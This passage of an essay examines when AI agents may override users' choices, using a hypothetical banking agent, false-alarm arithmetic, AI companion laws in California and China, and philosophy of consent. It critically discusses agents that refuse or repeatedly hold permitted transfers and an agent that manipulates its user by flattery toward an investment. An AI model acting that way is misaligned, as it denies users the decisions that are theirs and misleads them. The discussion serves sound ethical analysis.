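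Clinicians don't fully agree with one another either. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 of the models' replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed between 71% and 77% of the time, clearly more than the 50% expected by chance. But they were rating text they could read in full. It is harder to judge whether the person reading a reply was thinking clearly, and these percentages don't measure agreement about that. If experts disagree on this judgment too, a developer has no single set of right answers to train a detector on, and some clinicians will disagree with the detector's results.

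Doctors assessing a patient's capacity to make a decision usually check whether she understands the facts, sees that they apply to her, can reason about them and can express a choice. They do this mostly by talking to her about the specific decision. A general detector for mania gives them, at most, a reason to start that conversation.

Mood also shows over time, and an agent can learn more from the manic user's three frantic nights than from tonight's message. But OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the places where the company's safeguards need strengthening. By October 2025 the company estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a new set of hard, long conversations, though this again measured the models' behavior and not their ability to spot a change in the user.

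### Guessing a user's age

A user's age should be easier to judge, because a passport can prove it. Rules about age also remove the need to judge whether each minor's choice is voluntary. They give minors as a group more protection, whether or not a particular 17-year-old understands what she is doing.

OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the evidence its system uses to predict a user's age: the general topics she discusses, the times of day she is active, how she uses the account and how old the account is. The prediction can override the date of birth she gave and can change later, so someone who has used the adult version for months may be moved to the teenage one. That version may limit graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play, dangerous viral challenges and content about extreme dieting. An adult can undo the change by sending a live selfie or an identity document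 to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days. Once she has undone the change, OpenAI stops predicting her age.

The system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. The Decoder, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that it classed about 12% of minors as adults, which would be about 12 million teenagers out of some 100 million underage users a week. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom the system put in the teenage version and who worried that proving their age would compromise their privacy. A teacher who asks about algebra homework every afternoon may look a lot like a pupil. OpenAI could miss fewer teenagers by treating more doubtful accounts as underage, but then more adults would have to show their face or passport to a company they don't know.

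If the system wrongly puts an adult in the teenage version, she loses some liberty for protection she doesn't need. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* promises such users a "fast, simple way" to correct the mistake, and the correction lasts. But if an agent wrongly takes a user for manic, she has no document that proves her current state of mind.

### What the law requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default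 remind her at least every three hours that she isn't talking to a human and should take a break. None of this requires the operator to judge whether a choice is voluntary. Operators respond to what the user says, mostly by giving her information.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. They don't have to report how many of those users were really in danger, so the public won't learn how often the referrals were warranted.

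California has since gone further for minors. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that a law signed on September 10 sets time limits for them and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. OpenAI supported the law, SB 1119, which is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025.

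China's rules also cover adults. They took effect on July 15, 2026, and apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. The providers' duties increase with the danger, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). When a provider finds that a user has extreme mood swings, it must generate calming content and encourage her to seek help. When it finds that her life or health is clearly under threat, for instance because she is attempting suicide, it must intervene to help and promptly tell her guardian or emergency contact. The same duty applies when she faces or has already suffered a major loss of property. When a user registers, the provider must collect information such as her age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact.

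Providers must also identify minors, switch them to a special mode or take other prescribed measures, and offer a way to complain. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents that reminder as a duty toward users who show signs of dependence, but the translated article of the rules applies it to everyone.

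The user's bank agent would probably fall outside both California's 2025 law and the Chinese rules, because both exclude various tools for work and business. But suppose the calm user lives in China and tells a companion app about her plan. If making an investment that is likely to fail counts as facing a major loss, the article requires the provider to call her emergency contact, whether or not she understands the risk. Its drafters may have had fraud in mind, and a soft paternalist could support the call when the user is a victim who doesn't know she is being deceived. For a gambler who knows the odds, the call would be hard paternalism, even though she could still send the money.

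### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a very accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

In this example, 0.15% of 1,000,000 users are in danger. The detector flags 90% of the people in danger (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Both accuracy figures are invented for illustration.

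| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are right, or about 12%. A flag is still informative, because a flagged user is about 80 times as likely to be in danger as the average user (12% compared with 0.15%). For half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one in 740 safe users, instead of one in 100.

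Human review makes the flags more accurate. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and dismiss 90% of the false ones. That leaves 1,215 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so 55% are now correct, but the system misses 285 people in danger instead of 150. This calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the detector's. In practice both read the same words, and a novelist's draft of a suicide note could mislead both, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

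### How sure an agent has to be

How much certainty an agent needs depends on what it proposes to do. Let *p* be the probability that the user's choice is not voluntary enough, *H* the harm that stepping in would avert if it isn't, and *L* the wrong of interfering if it is. On average, stepping in does *pH* worth of good and (1 − *p*)*L* worth of wrong. It is therefore justified when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

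Adding *pL* to both sides gives *p*(*L* + *H*) > *L*, and so the rule is to intervene if

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *H*).

Suppose *H* is 20. If a short delay does a wrong of 1, it is justified only if *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. If a refusal does a wrong of 40, perhaps because the offer closes tonight and she can't use another app, *p* has to be above 40/60, or about 67%. Now suppose the bank's detector for manic decisions is as accurate as the one in the table, and manic decisions are just as rare. A flag then makes *p* about 12%, so the agent may ask her a question or hold the money briefly, but it may not refuse.

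The answer then changes *p*. If 90% of flagged users who are choosing voluntarily can explain clearly what the transfer will do, and 30% of those who are manic can too, a clear answer would lower *p* to about 4%, which would no longer justify even the short delay. A confused answer would raise it to about 49%, which would justify a longer hold but still not the refusal.

A detector for suicidal intent needs more care, because it flags danger, while *p* is the probability that the choice is not voluntary. Feinberg refused to presume that people who plan suicide have disordered minds. If 12% of flagged people were in danger and half of those were choosing voluntarily, *p* would be only 6%. But *H* is far higher when someone may die, so the rule still supports asking and trying to gain time.

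### What the rule leaves out

Under the rule, a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong of overruling a voluntary choice. If *H* rises to 4,000 while *L* stays at 40, the agent may refuse whenever *p* is above 1%. In a group of users just above that threshold, 99 of every 100 are choosing voluntarily, and the agent refuses them all. It still cites voluntariness as its reason, but for those 99 the effect is the same as a ban. Feinberg would let the agent delay users only long enough to find out which of them are choosing voluntarily. The formula contains no such limit, so the developer has to add one.

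A calculation for one evening also leaves out how false alarms accumulate over a year. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of unimpaired users each week, and its errors fell at random, about 41% of them would have at least one false alarm in a year. But errors are more likely to fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a nurse who banks at night or someone who writes violent fiction. Each interruption may be trivial, but the formula understates the complaint of a person who is interrupted every week.

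*H* is the harm that the intervention averts. If the intervention may fail, *H* is less than the harm the user risks. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes an ethical framework for AI that speaks to users in a humanlike, caring way. It argues that people turned away by one system often move to less regulated ones. If the user sends the money through another app five minutes later, the refusal has averted no harm. The paper also points out that users learn which disclosures lead to restrictions. A woman who told her agent about her diagnosis, and found that it treated her choices with more suspicion afterwards, may not mention her next episode.

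Whoever runs the system chooses the numbers, and a company's risks differ from the user's. SB 243 lets a person injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but a needless crisis referral does not violate it. China's rules allow fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a provider's violation endangers someone's life or health and harm results. A company that weighs only its own risks will therefore set *L* too low and interrupt people more than their interests justify.

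### Degree and certainty

It is easy to confuse how voluntary a choice is with how sure the agent can be about that. If a user mentions that she has had two glasses of wine, the agent can be fairly sure that she is slightly impaired. More questions won't change that, so the agent only has to decide whether a slightly impaired choice is voluntary enough for a $40,000 transfer. Another user who makes many typing errors may be very drunk, or she may be sober and typing with one thumb on a bus. A question could settle which. A developer who treats a 30% chance of severe impairment as mild impairment will handle both users the same way and get at least one of them wrong.

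The standard of voluntariness rises with the stakes, and a higher standard raises *p*. Suppose the agent scores voluntariness from 0 to 100 and places tonight's choice somewhere between 60 and 80, with every value equally likely. The chance that the choice falls short is 10% if the stakes require a score of at least 62 and 80% if they require 76, although neither the person's state nor the evidence has changed. A bigger possible loss also raises *H*, which lowers the *p* that the agent needs before it acts, so the size of the loss counts twice in favor of intervening. Both steps are legitimate, but a developer who leaves a generous margin of safety at each may build an agent that stops nearly everyone who wants to do something risky.

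### How a check becomes an overruling

A system can apply a test of voluntariness that no voluntary chooser could pass, often because it treats the content of a choice as proof that the chooser is unfit to make it. Feinberg warned against this circular reasoning, which is easy to build into software. If developers train a detector on transfers that customers later regretted, it may come to treat large bets on obscure investments as a sign of mania. It will then flag a calm user because of what she wants to buy. Developers can test for this by giving the detector pairs of conversations that differ only in what the user plans to buy. If the score jumps when a speculative coin replaces a savings bond, the detector is reacting to the investment rather than to the user's state of mind.

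ChatGPT's refusal to give instructions for suicide doesn't depend on any finding about the person who asks. OpenAI can defend it by arguing that nobody could reliably tell from a chat which few people are competent and settled in their decision, and that a mistake would be fatal. But if a competent person asked and ChatGPT refused only for her own good, the refusal would be hard paternalism toward her.

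A suspicious system can also misread protest. Both the manic user and the calm one will probably object if the agent holds their money. If they are equally likely to object, an objection should not change *p*. It is evidence of impairment only if impaired users object more often, or in some recognizable way, such as by making claims the agent can see are false. If objecting does raise *p*, agreeing must lower it, because the agent's estimate before it asks must equal the average of its possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is. An agent that becomes more suspicious whatever the user says is therefore not using the answers as evidence.

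Xu and colleagues say that a system should take a user's account of her own situation "as evidence rather than as symptom", and that her disagreement should be able to affect what happens next. But they also say that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy, since a person under someone else's control may state her decision firmly and one who has handed over her judgment may be content. This second claim is better read as meaning that some statements are more informative than others, because taken literally it would leave a calm user with nothing useful to say. Almost anyone can say "I'm fine", but fewer people in a manic state could explain that the bank can't recall the money, what they would live on if it were gone and why they still want to go ahead.

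Finally, a check can go on too long. Holding the money until morning is a delay, but an agent that finds a reason to hold it again each morning has refused to release it. Xu and colleagues propose that a system's assessment should expire along with the situation that prompted it, rather than become a lasting label. OpenAI's age check makes no further predictions about adults once they have proved their age. Because an agent could always claim that it is still assessing someone's state of mind, the developer would have to decide beforehand how long it may wait and which answers release the money.

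### When the AI has weakened the choice itself

Feinberg counts manipulation among the things that make a choice less voluntary, and the manipulator may be the AI. Suppose the agent suggested the investment three weeks ago and has praised the user's boldness every night since. Nobody has threatened her or lied to her about the facts, but she might never have wanted the investment without the agent. Xu and colleagues describe how a warm tone and gentle repetition can make a recommendation feel like the user's own idea. They also describe a slower process in which users stop working out their own reasons and consulting people who might disagree with them.

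China's rules deal with this directly. Providers may not flatter users so much that it causes emotional dependence and damages users' real relationships, manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate interests, or make dependence a goal of the service. These duties restrict the provider, not the user, so they aren't paternalistic toward her in the way that a blocked transfer is.

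Likewise, if the agent's own conduct has impaired her choice, it should first correct that conduct by telling her that it pushed the investment too hard and giving her the arguments against it. It owes her this whether or not the investment is a good one, just as a salesman owes the truth to a customer he has misled, even if she would have enjoyed the product. Holding her money without telling her any of this would interfere with her a second time.

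Asking her is also a weaker test here, because a user who has come to rely on the agent may agree to wait because it suggested waiting, just as she agreed to invest because it suggested investing. The agent should encourage her to speak to her sister or an independent adviser, who could give her a view that it hasn't shaped. Whether to do so remains her decision, unless there is separate evidence that she can't make it.

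Protective measures can themselves cause harm. Xu and colleagues borrow the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for weakness that an attempt to help creates or worsens, as when a system comforts a lonely person so reliably that she sees even less of her friends. An agent that steps in before every risky payment could do something similar if its user stops checking payments herself because she expects it to catch her mistakes. Her later choices would then be less well informed, and a detector would trigger more interventions.

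Such patterns appear only over many conversations, so they would be hard to detect if assessments expired as proposed. The developer might record how often the agent has recommended this investment and whether it has ever argued against it, instead of storing a judgment about the user's state of mind.

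## Hypothetical consent: what a person would have agreed to

A woman arrives unconscious at an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent to give one, and she can't provide it. Almost everyone thinks they should go ahead, and the natural explanation is that she would have agreed if she had been awake. This is an appeal to hypothetical consent in which the only imagined change is that she is conscious.

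Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends hypothetical consent against two common objections, but his defense supports much less than a developer would need to justify an agent holding up a user's payment. The developer may hope that if hypothetical consent can justify a transfusion, it can also justify the delay, on the grounds that the user would have agreed to it if she had stopped to think. This argument sounds more respectful than telling her that the agent knows best, because it appeals to her own wishes. It also seems easier to make than a soft paternalist argument, since the developer doesn't have to show that anything was wrong with her choice.

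### Two objections

Consent is something people do. When an owner tells a neighbor he may borrow her ladder, she makes it permissible for him to take it, and she has this power because the ladder is hers. If she never said anything, she has not used the power, and it is hard to see why it should matter that she would have. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does not relieve thirst.

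The best-known version of this objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who defined paternalism). He wrote that hypothetical consent is "no consent at all", rather than a pale form of it. According to the legal scholar Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, Dworkin's targets were two ambitious theories. John Rawls derived principles of justice from an agreement people would make in imagined conditions, and Richard Posner used imagined consent to argue that judges should decide cases to maximize wealth.

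A different objection starts from the patient's reasons. Presumably she would have consented because she wants to go on living, fears death, and cares about people and projects that she will lose if she dies. But these already seem to be reasons enough to give her the blood. Her imagined consent then looks like a by-product of the reasons, and the doctors could leave it out of their justification. Enoch sets this out as the Transitivity Argument. The "Normative Upshot" is the moral result that someone wants to justify, and the "Underlying Reasons" are whatever would have led the person to consent:

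1. The Normative Upshot (that the transfusion is permissible) holds in virtue of hypothetical consent.
2. The patient would consent in virtue of the Underlying Reasons (that she wants to live, and so on).
3. The in-virtue-of relation is transitive. If A holds in virtue of B, and B holds in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. Therefore, the Normative Upshot holds in virtue of the Underlying Reasons.
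5. Therefore, hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the Normative Upshot.

This argument should worry a developer more than a doctor. If it succeeds, the doctor can still point to the patient's reasons for living, but a developer who blocks a payment and says "she would have agreed" means only that the money is safer in the bank. If the user's choice to pay was voluntary enough, blocking the payment for that reason is hard paternalism, and the appeal to consent hides this.

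Enoch rejects two quick objections to the argument. One is that step 2 is false because the patient would consent for no reason. But people choose imagined conditions such as being awake, informed or rational because a patient in those conditions responds better to reasons. The other is that "in virtue of" may describe a psychological cause in step 2 and a moral justification in step 1, so the steps don't connect. That may be right when a patient would consent for bad reasons, but not when the reasons are good.

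Another possible reply is that hypothetical consent is only evidence of what is right. A Christian who asks "What would Jesus do?" may think the answer reveals the right act without making it right. Enoch allows that hypothetical consent may do no more than this in small matters, such as touching a sleeping train passenger to wake him at the last stop. But actual consent often does more than provide evidence, so hypothetical consent would be a poor substitute if it did only that.

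### Why imagined consent can still matter

Enoch accepts the argument through step 4 but rejects the move to step 5. He uses an analogy with chemistry. Whether a substance dissolves in water depends on its physical structure, and several different structures may make it soluble. If some biological effect occurs whenever the substance is soluble, whichever structure it has, then its solubility best explains the effect, because naming one structure would leave out the others that would have worked as well. Such a property, which philosophers call multiply realizable, can explain an effect even though it depends on something more basic.

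The patient's consent could be multiply realizable too. She might have consented because she was afraid to die, loved life, felt a duty to her family, obeyed doctors blindly, or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in roughly all and only the cases in which she would have consented, whatever her reason, then the fact that she would have consented explains why it is permissible. People already treat actual consent this way. A surgeon needs a patient to say yes but doesn't usually need her to have a particular reason.

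This reply only shows that the Transitivity Argument is not conclusive. Anyone who appeals to hypothetical consent still has to show that the person's reasons don't matter under the conditions they specify. That is plausible for "if she had been conscious" and "if he had known that the bridge was unsafe". It is much less plausible for "if he had been rational", at least when being rational means responding to good reasons. Asking what he would accept if he were rational then amounts to asking what there is good reason to accept. A developer who says that a user would have agreed "if she had been sensible" has the same problem.

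Hypothetical consent can also matter morally without making an act permissible. Enoch points out that someone who thinks boxing is wrong even between willing boxers will still usually think it worse to punch a person who never agreed to fight. Similarly, a well-founded belief that a user would have welcomed an intervention might make the intervention less wrong, even if it is still impermissible.

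### Five patients

To find out when hypothetical consent matters, Enoch asks why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent can serve the same purpose. He compares five patients who will die without a blood transfusion. Two are Christian Scientists, whose religion, as he describes it, forbids transfusions, and two are terrified of needles.

| Patient | Attitude to the transfusion | May the doctors give it? |
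|---|---|---|
| Unconscious Patient | Would agree if awake | Yes, and perhaps they must |
| Unconscious Anxious Patient | Would refuse if awake, out of fear | Yes, and perhaps they must |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse if awake, on religious grounds | Unsure, but harder to justify than for the unconscious anxious patient |
| Conscious Anxious Patient | Refuses out of fear | Unsure |
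| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses on religious grounds | Unsure, but harder to justify than for the conscious anxious patient |

These are his intuitive judgments, and they are hard to explain. Asking what the unconscious patients would say if they were awake doesn't distinguish the anxious patient from the Christian Scientist, because both would refuse. Asking what they would say if they were rational doesn't help either, since we can suppose that both would then accept the blood. Nor does later approval explain the difference, since both might be glad afterwards.

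Enoch explains the difference by how deep each refusal goes. The anxious patient may regard his fear as an affliction and wish he could get rid of it. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse, wants to be someone who refuses, and considers her faith part of who she is. Enoch takes this distinction between deep and shallow desires from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who wrote about the desires people have concerning their own desires. On this view, giving the Christian Scientist blood is an assault on her self, whether or not she is awake. Giving the anxious patient blood while he is unconscious involves no such assault and requires no physical restraint.

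But the doctors may seem to need only the patients' commitments, not their hypothetical consent. Enoch answers that the two are very close, because respecting someone's deep commitments largely means treating her as she would agree to be treated if those commitments, rather than her passing fears, decided the matter. It doesn't matter to the doctor which commitments they are. A Jehovah's Witness who would refuse blood has the same claim as the Christian Scientist, though the doctor may think both religions are mistaken.

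Enoch also tries to separate commitments from hypothetical consent with the case of a weak-willed Christian Scientist, who is as devout as any other but would give in and ask for a blood transfusion if he were facing death. Enoch thinks the doctors clearly should give him the transfusion if he is awake and asks for it. If he is unconscious, his commitments count against the transfusion and his hypothetical consent counts in favor. Enoch isn't sure what the doctors should do then, but he thinks the case differs from that of a steadfast believer and from that of a patient with no religious objection. If so, commitments and hypothetical consent each make some difference.

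The case of the unconscious anxious patient is a weaker part of the theory. He would say no if anyone asked him, so the doctors can claim his hypothetical consent only by setting aside his fear. That requires them to decide which of his wishes are really his. Simons sees some force in the moral distinction between him and the Christian Scientist, but isn't convinced that it makes one transfusion permissible and the other not. Simons is firmer about the law. He thinks a doctor should be liable for battery for giving the anxious patient a transfusion if the doctor knows that the patient has signed a form clearly refusing it.

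Simons's position is the safer one for an AI agent to adopt. Two users might both tell their agents never to contact their families about money, one because of a lifelong belief in privacy and the other because she is embarrassed about her debts, though she wishes she weren't. An agent that gave the embarrassed user's instruction less weight would be treating her refusal as a symptom, even though both users have the same right to decide who knows about their finances.

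### Who has the last say

At dinner, Enoch asks his daughter for the salt, and she keeps it from him because she is worried about his health. He explains that he understands the risk, that it is his body, and that he still wants the salt. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy by denying him the last say over his own dinner. But she doesn't threaten anything he is deeply committed to, since nobody's life story depends on how salty a meal is.

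Enoch concludes that "autonomy" covers two concerns. Nonalienation is the concern that people live by their own deep commitments, and sovereignty is the concern that they have the last say over certain matters. The two usually go together, because people who control their own lives tend to live by what they care about, but they can conflict. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2024), Enoch imagines that he is deeply committed to a diet but is about to eat a fancy dessert when his son takes it away. This makes Enoch's life fit his commitments better, but if he insists on having the dessert, his son has violated his sovereignty.

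Hypothetical consent can sometimes answer the concern for nonalienation. If someone can't speak for herself, treating her in a way her own commitments would lead her to accept can keep her life in line with them. But hypothetical consent can't answer the concern for sovereignty. If the decision about the salt is the father's to make and he has made it, it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently under other conditions. On this point Enoch agrees with Ronald Dworkin that hypothetical consent is no consent at all.

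Consent to sex shows how strong the concern for sovereignty can be. Once someone has said no, nothing she would have said in other circumstances can make sex permissible. Enoch thinks political authority is nearly as clear a case. A dictatorship whose policies happened to match everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship, because the people it governed would have no say. He therefore considers it hopeless to justify the state's authority by hypothetical consent.

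A harder example is a composer who seems to have written a wrong note. A performer who corrects it may be respecting her sovereignty, since she presumably never decided to write that note. But if she is in the room and insists that it is no mistake, the performer can't claim to respect her sovereignty by changing it. An agent could apply the same reasoning to a user who types $400,000 when she has only ever mentioned $40,000. It should ask her whether she made a slip. If she confirms the larger amount, the agent can no longer claim to be following her real instruction by sending the smaller one.

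Violating sovereignty may still sometimes be right. Enoch leaves open whether the doctors may give blood to the conscious, anxious patient who is refusing it out loud. If they may, it is because saving his life matters more than letting him decide, not because a calmer version of him would have agreed. The doctors would need to admit that they were overruling him and defend doing so, either as hard paternalism or by showing that his fear made the refusal not voluntary enough.

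Some philosophers doubt that sovereignty has any value. Enoch mentions Valdman, who argued in 2010 that something very like it has none. If that is right, a developer who knew a user's commitments well could overrule her whenever she strayed from them, and she would have no complaint. The salt example makes this hard to accept, because a father who loses the argument about his own dinner has a complaint even if he wouldn't have enjoyed the salt.

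Respecting both concerns separately is not always enough either. Enoch imagines a man who keeps kosher but is tempted by bacon, and a cafeteria owner who moves the bacon away from eye level to help him resist. The man can still take the bacon, so he keeps the last say, and he ends up living by his commitments. But he would have been more autonomous if he had kept kosher by his own decision rather than because of where the owner put the bacon. An agent that hid a risky investment at the bottom of a list, confident that the user would approve of this, would fall short in the same way.

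### Feinberg's substitutes for consent

Three decades earlier, Feinberg had surveyed the substitutes for consent in *Harm to Self*. He treats consent as an act, done through words, or through gestures or conduct that people conventionally understand as agreement. By consenting, a person takes over some of the other party's responsibility for what happens. If two men agree to a fistfight and both get hurt, neither can complain that the other wronged him by throwing a punch. Lawyers express this in the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, "no wrong is done to a willing person."

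An inferred desire doesn't amount to consent. A person may like something, approve of it and even want it, but refuse it for reasons of her own. Suppose a user has looked at the same coat every evening for a month. Her AI agent can infer that she wants it, but if the agent buys the coat, it has spent her money without her consent. She may have been enjoying the thought of a coat she had decided not to buy.

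Dispositional consent, which is closer to actual consent, is a person's readiness to agree if someone asked her now. Others infer it when they can't ask. Feinberg's example is a man with his back to an oncoming truck. A bystander who has no time even to shout may push him out of the way with some violence, and the man will have no grievance afterwards. The bystander is acting on the reasonable expectation that the man would authorize this push if there were time to ask, rather than on the man's general love of life.

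Feinberg accepts dispositional consent only under three conditions:

- The evidence that the person would agree is overwhelmingly strong, and not just a good guess.
- There is no opportunity to ask in the time available.
- The act is necessary to prevent a serious loss or harm, and not merely to bring a benefit.

He admits that the conditions are vague and will leave many borderline cases. The best evidence is what the person has said on the subject before, in conversation, letters or public documents. She may have changed her mind since, so others should give her a last chance to do so if they can. If they can't, what she last said is still the best guide.

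Tacit consent, unlike hypothetical consent, is actual consent expressed without words. Feinberg borrows an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons, in which a board chairman proposes to meet again next Thursday and asks whether anyone objects. After a full minute of silence, he notes that everyone has agreed. The silence counts as agreement because the members heard the question, had time to object, and understood what their silence would mean.

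Software designers often treat silence as consent, but many of their products don't meet these conditions. If an agent tells its user at 2 a.m. that it will hold her transfer until morning unless she objects, and she reads the message and puts down her phone, she has arguably agreed to wait. If the message appears after she has fallen asleep, she hasn't agreed to anything. Nor has she agreed to a sentence in the terms of service that she never read. An agent can't treat her silence as consent unless it has good reason to think she saw the question.

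Feinberg also counts prior consent as actual consent, provided it was valid when given and the person could have withdrawn it since. But he denies that later approval can turn an intrusion into something the person had agreed to, and he calls the imagined consent of a perfectly rational person a counterfeit.

### Why guessing is no substitute for asking

Dispositional consent depends on an inference, and even a good inference can be wrong. If someone could have asked quickly and easily but chose to guess, Feinberg thinks the guess transfers no responsibility to the other person. She keeps her right to complain, because the decision was hers and the guesser made it for her.

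Simons reaches the same conclusion, although he disagrees with Feinberg about what consent is. He defines consent in tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) as a person's willingness to let something happen, whether or not she communicates it. But he calls actual consent the "gold standard" and thinks the law should insist on it whenever feasible, rather than rely on even a reliable prediction of her willingness. If predictions were enough, a nurse could treat patients without asking them, based on good estimates of what typical patients want.

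The draft rules of American tort law that Simons discusses therefore set two requirements for acting on presumed consent. The person must have no reason to believe that the other would have refused. He must also be justified in going ahead without actual consent, for example because there is an emergency or because custom allows a minor contact such as a tap on the shoulder. In one of Simons's examples, two acquaintances are staying in a cabin in the woods. While one sleeps, the other hears drunken strangers outside, padlocks the cabin to keep his companion safe, and goes to talk to the strangers for a few minutes. He isn't liable for false imprisonment, even if his companion wakes before he returns. But he could not have relied on presumed consent if his companion had been awake and had asked him to leave the door unlocked.

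People can also care about being asked, whatever their answer would be. Enoch reports an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil about a colleague who is away from his office. He would gladly lend his book to anyone who asked, but he would resent someone taking it without asking. A perfect prediction that he would say yes doesn't entitle anyone to borrow it. In the same way, a user might agree every time her agent suggested waiting until morning, and still object if it began waiting without asking her.

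An AI agent can almost always ask, since it is usually in conversation with its user and the question takes a few seconds. Feinberg's condition that there be no opportunity to ask will therefore rarely hold while the user is awake. The agent can still make small choices without asking. If it books a train for her, it can choose a window seat because she usually does, just as one moviegoer can tap another on the shoulder without asking first. Asking would be tiresome, and she can easily change the seat. But these choices fill in the details of her instruction, whereas an intervention goes against an instruction, so the agent would have to ignore an answer she has already given.

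If the user is awake, understands the question and says no, the agent has her answer and doesn't need to predict it. It may have excellent evidence that she would have said yes on another day or after a longer talk, but this only shows that it could try to persuade her. Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge is consistent with this. A stranger may hold the man back only because the man doesn't know the bridge is unsafe, and only until someone who speaks his language can tell him. An AI agent already shares a language with its user, so it can warn her.

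Developers also have some control over whether they get a chance to ask. A bystander can't prepare for a particular truck, but a company can foresee that its users will sometimes be asleep, on a plane or too ill to reply, and can ask them in advance what the agent should do then. If it chose not to ask, it can't excuse every later guess by saying there was no time.

### Whether a company may diagnose people's commitments

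Enoch cautions that doctors and relatives may need to ask which of a patient's wishes are central to who she is, but perhaps nobody wants the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments. He treats this as a practical problem with applying the theory that doesn't affect its moral point.

The caution seems to apply to companies too, even though they can't imprison anyone, their customers can usually leave, and an assistant that has read someone's messages for years may know more about her commitments than any official could. Sovereignty doesn't depend on who knows her best. Enoch's daughter presumably knows her father very well, and he still has the last say over the salt. A company also applies one method to millions of people, who can't see how it sorts their wishes into deep and shallow ones. It may also profit from the result. An investment platform that takes a commission, for example,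 has an interest in deciding that its customers deeply want to take risks and that their doubts are only nerves.

The caution should therefore apply to companies, but it can't be absolute. A hospital is an institution too, and its doctors have to use whatever they know about an unconscious patient. A company may reasonably use evidence about a person's commitments when she can't answer for herself, but not to overrule an answer she has given. It can also let her state her commitments in her own words, and show her what it has inferred so that she can correct it.

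### The transfer again

Dispositional consent does help in one version of the transfer case. Suppose the user scheduled her $40,000 payment last week for 6 a.m. today and is now on a flight without internet access, landing at nine. At midnight, regulators shut down the investment firm for fraud. Nobody who wanted to invest the money would want to send it to a firm that can no longer invest it, the loss would be serious, and the agent can't ask her before the payment is due. The agent may hold the payment until nine and should tell her as soon as she lands.

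Soft paternalism would permit the same delay, because she doesn't know about the fraud. But her dispositional consent also limits what the agent may do. She would almost certainly agree to a three-hour hold, but it is unclear whether she would want the agent to move the money to another fund. If the investment had only lost a tenth of its value, even the hold would be hard to defend. Some investors would sell then and others would buy more, so her instruction from last week would still be the best evidence of what she wants.

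In the original case she is awake at 2 a.m. and typing, so hypothetical consent provides much less justification for intervening. The agent doesn't have to guess what the uninformed user would say if she knew the transfer was irreversible, because it can tell her and find out. In the advance-refusal version, she gave an actual instruction last month, so the agent doesn't need to imagine one.

The calm user is in the same position as the father who wants the salt. Perhaps she has often said that security matters most to her, and the agent concludes that the investment conflicts with her deepest commitments. It may be right, and reminding her of what she said would help her. But if she replies that she knows this and wants to invest anyway, an agent that blocks the transfer in the name of her deeper self is practicing hard paternalism, as the son does when he takes the dessert.

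The manic user's case is harder, because her insistence may not be a voluntary decision. Hypothetical consent doesn't establish that her insistence is involuntary. But once the agent has separate evidence of mania, soft paternalism may allow several measures, and what she would agree to is a good reason for choosing one over another. If the agent knows that she once stopped speaking to a friend for discussing her illness with her family, it should prefer putting a hold on the money to messaging her sister.

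This fits an argument by the philosopher Schwan about patients' capacity to make decisions. Schwan argues that capacity matters because it makes a person's decisions about matters under her control more likely to fit her own commitments. The usual view is that respect for autonomy applies only to patients who have this capacity. But a patient who lacks it may still have commitments that others ought to respect. So even if the manic user can't make a sound decision about $40,000 tonight, the agent still has to take account of what she would want it to tell her sister.

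## Consent from a more rational self or a later self

The woman in the emergency room would have agreed to the transfusion if she had been awake. A user who types an instruction at 2 a.m. is already awake, so a developer who claims her agreement to an intervention must imagine a larger change. The developer might appeal to idealized consent, claiming that she would agree if she were more rational, or to future-oriented consent, predicting that she will be glad of the intervention next month. Gerald Dworkin examined both ideas in his 1972 article on paternalism and gave each a limited role.

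### Insurance against one's own irrationality

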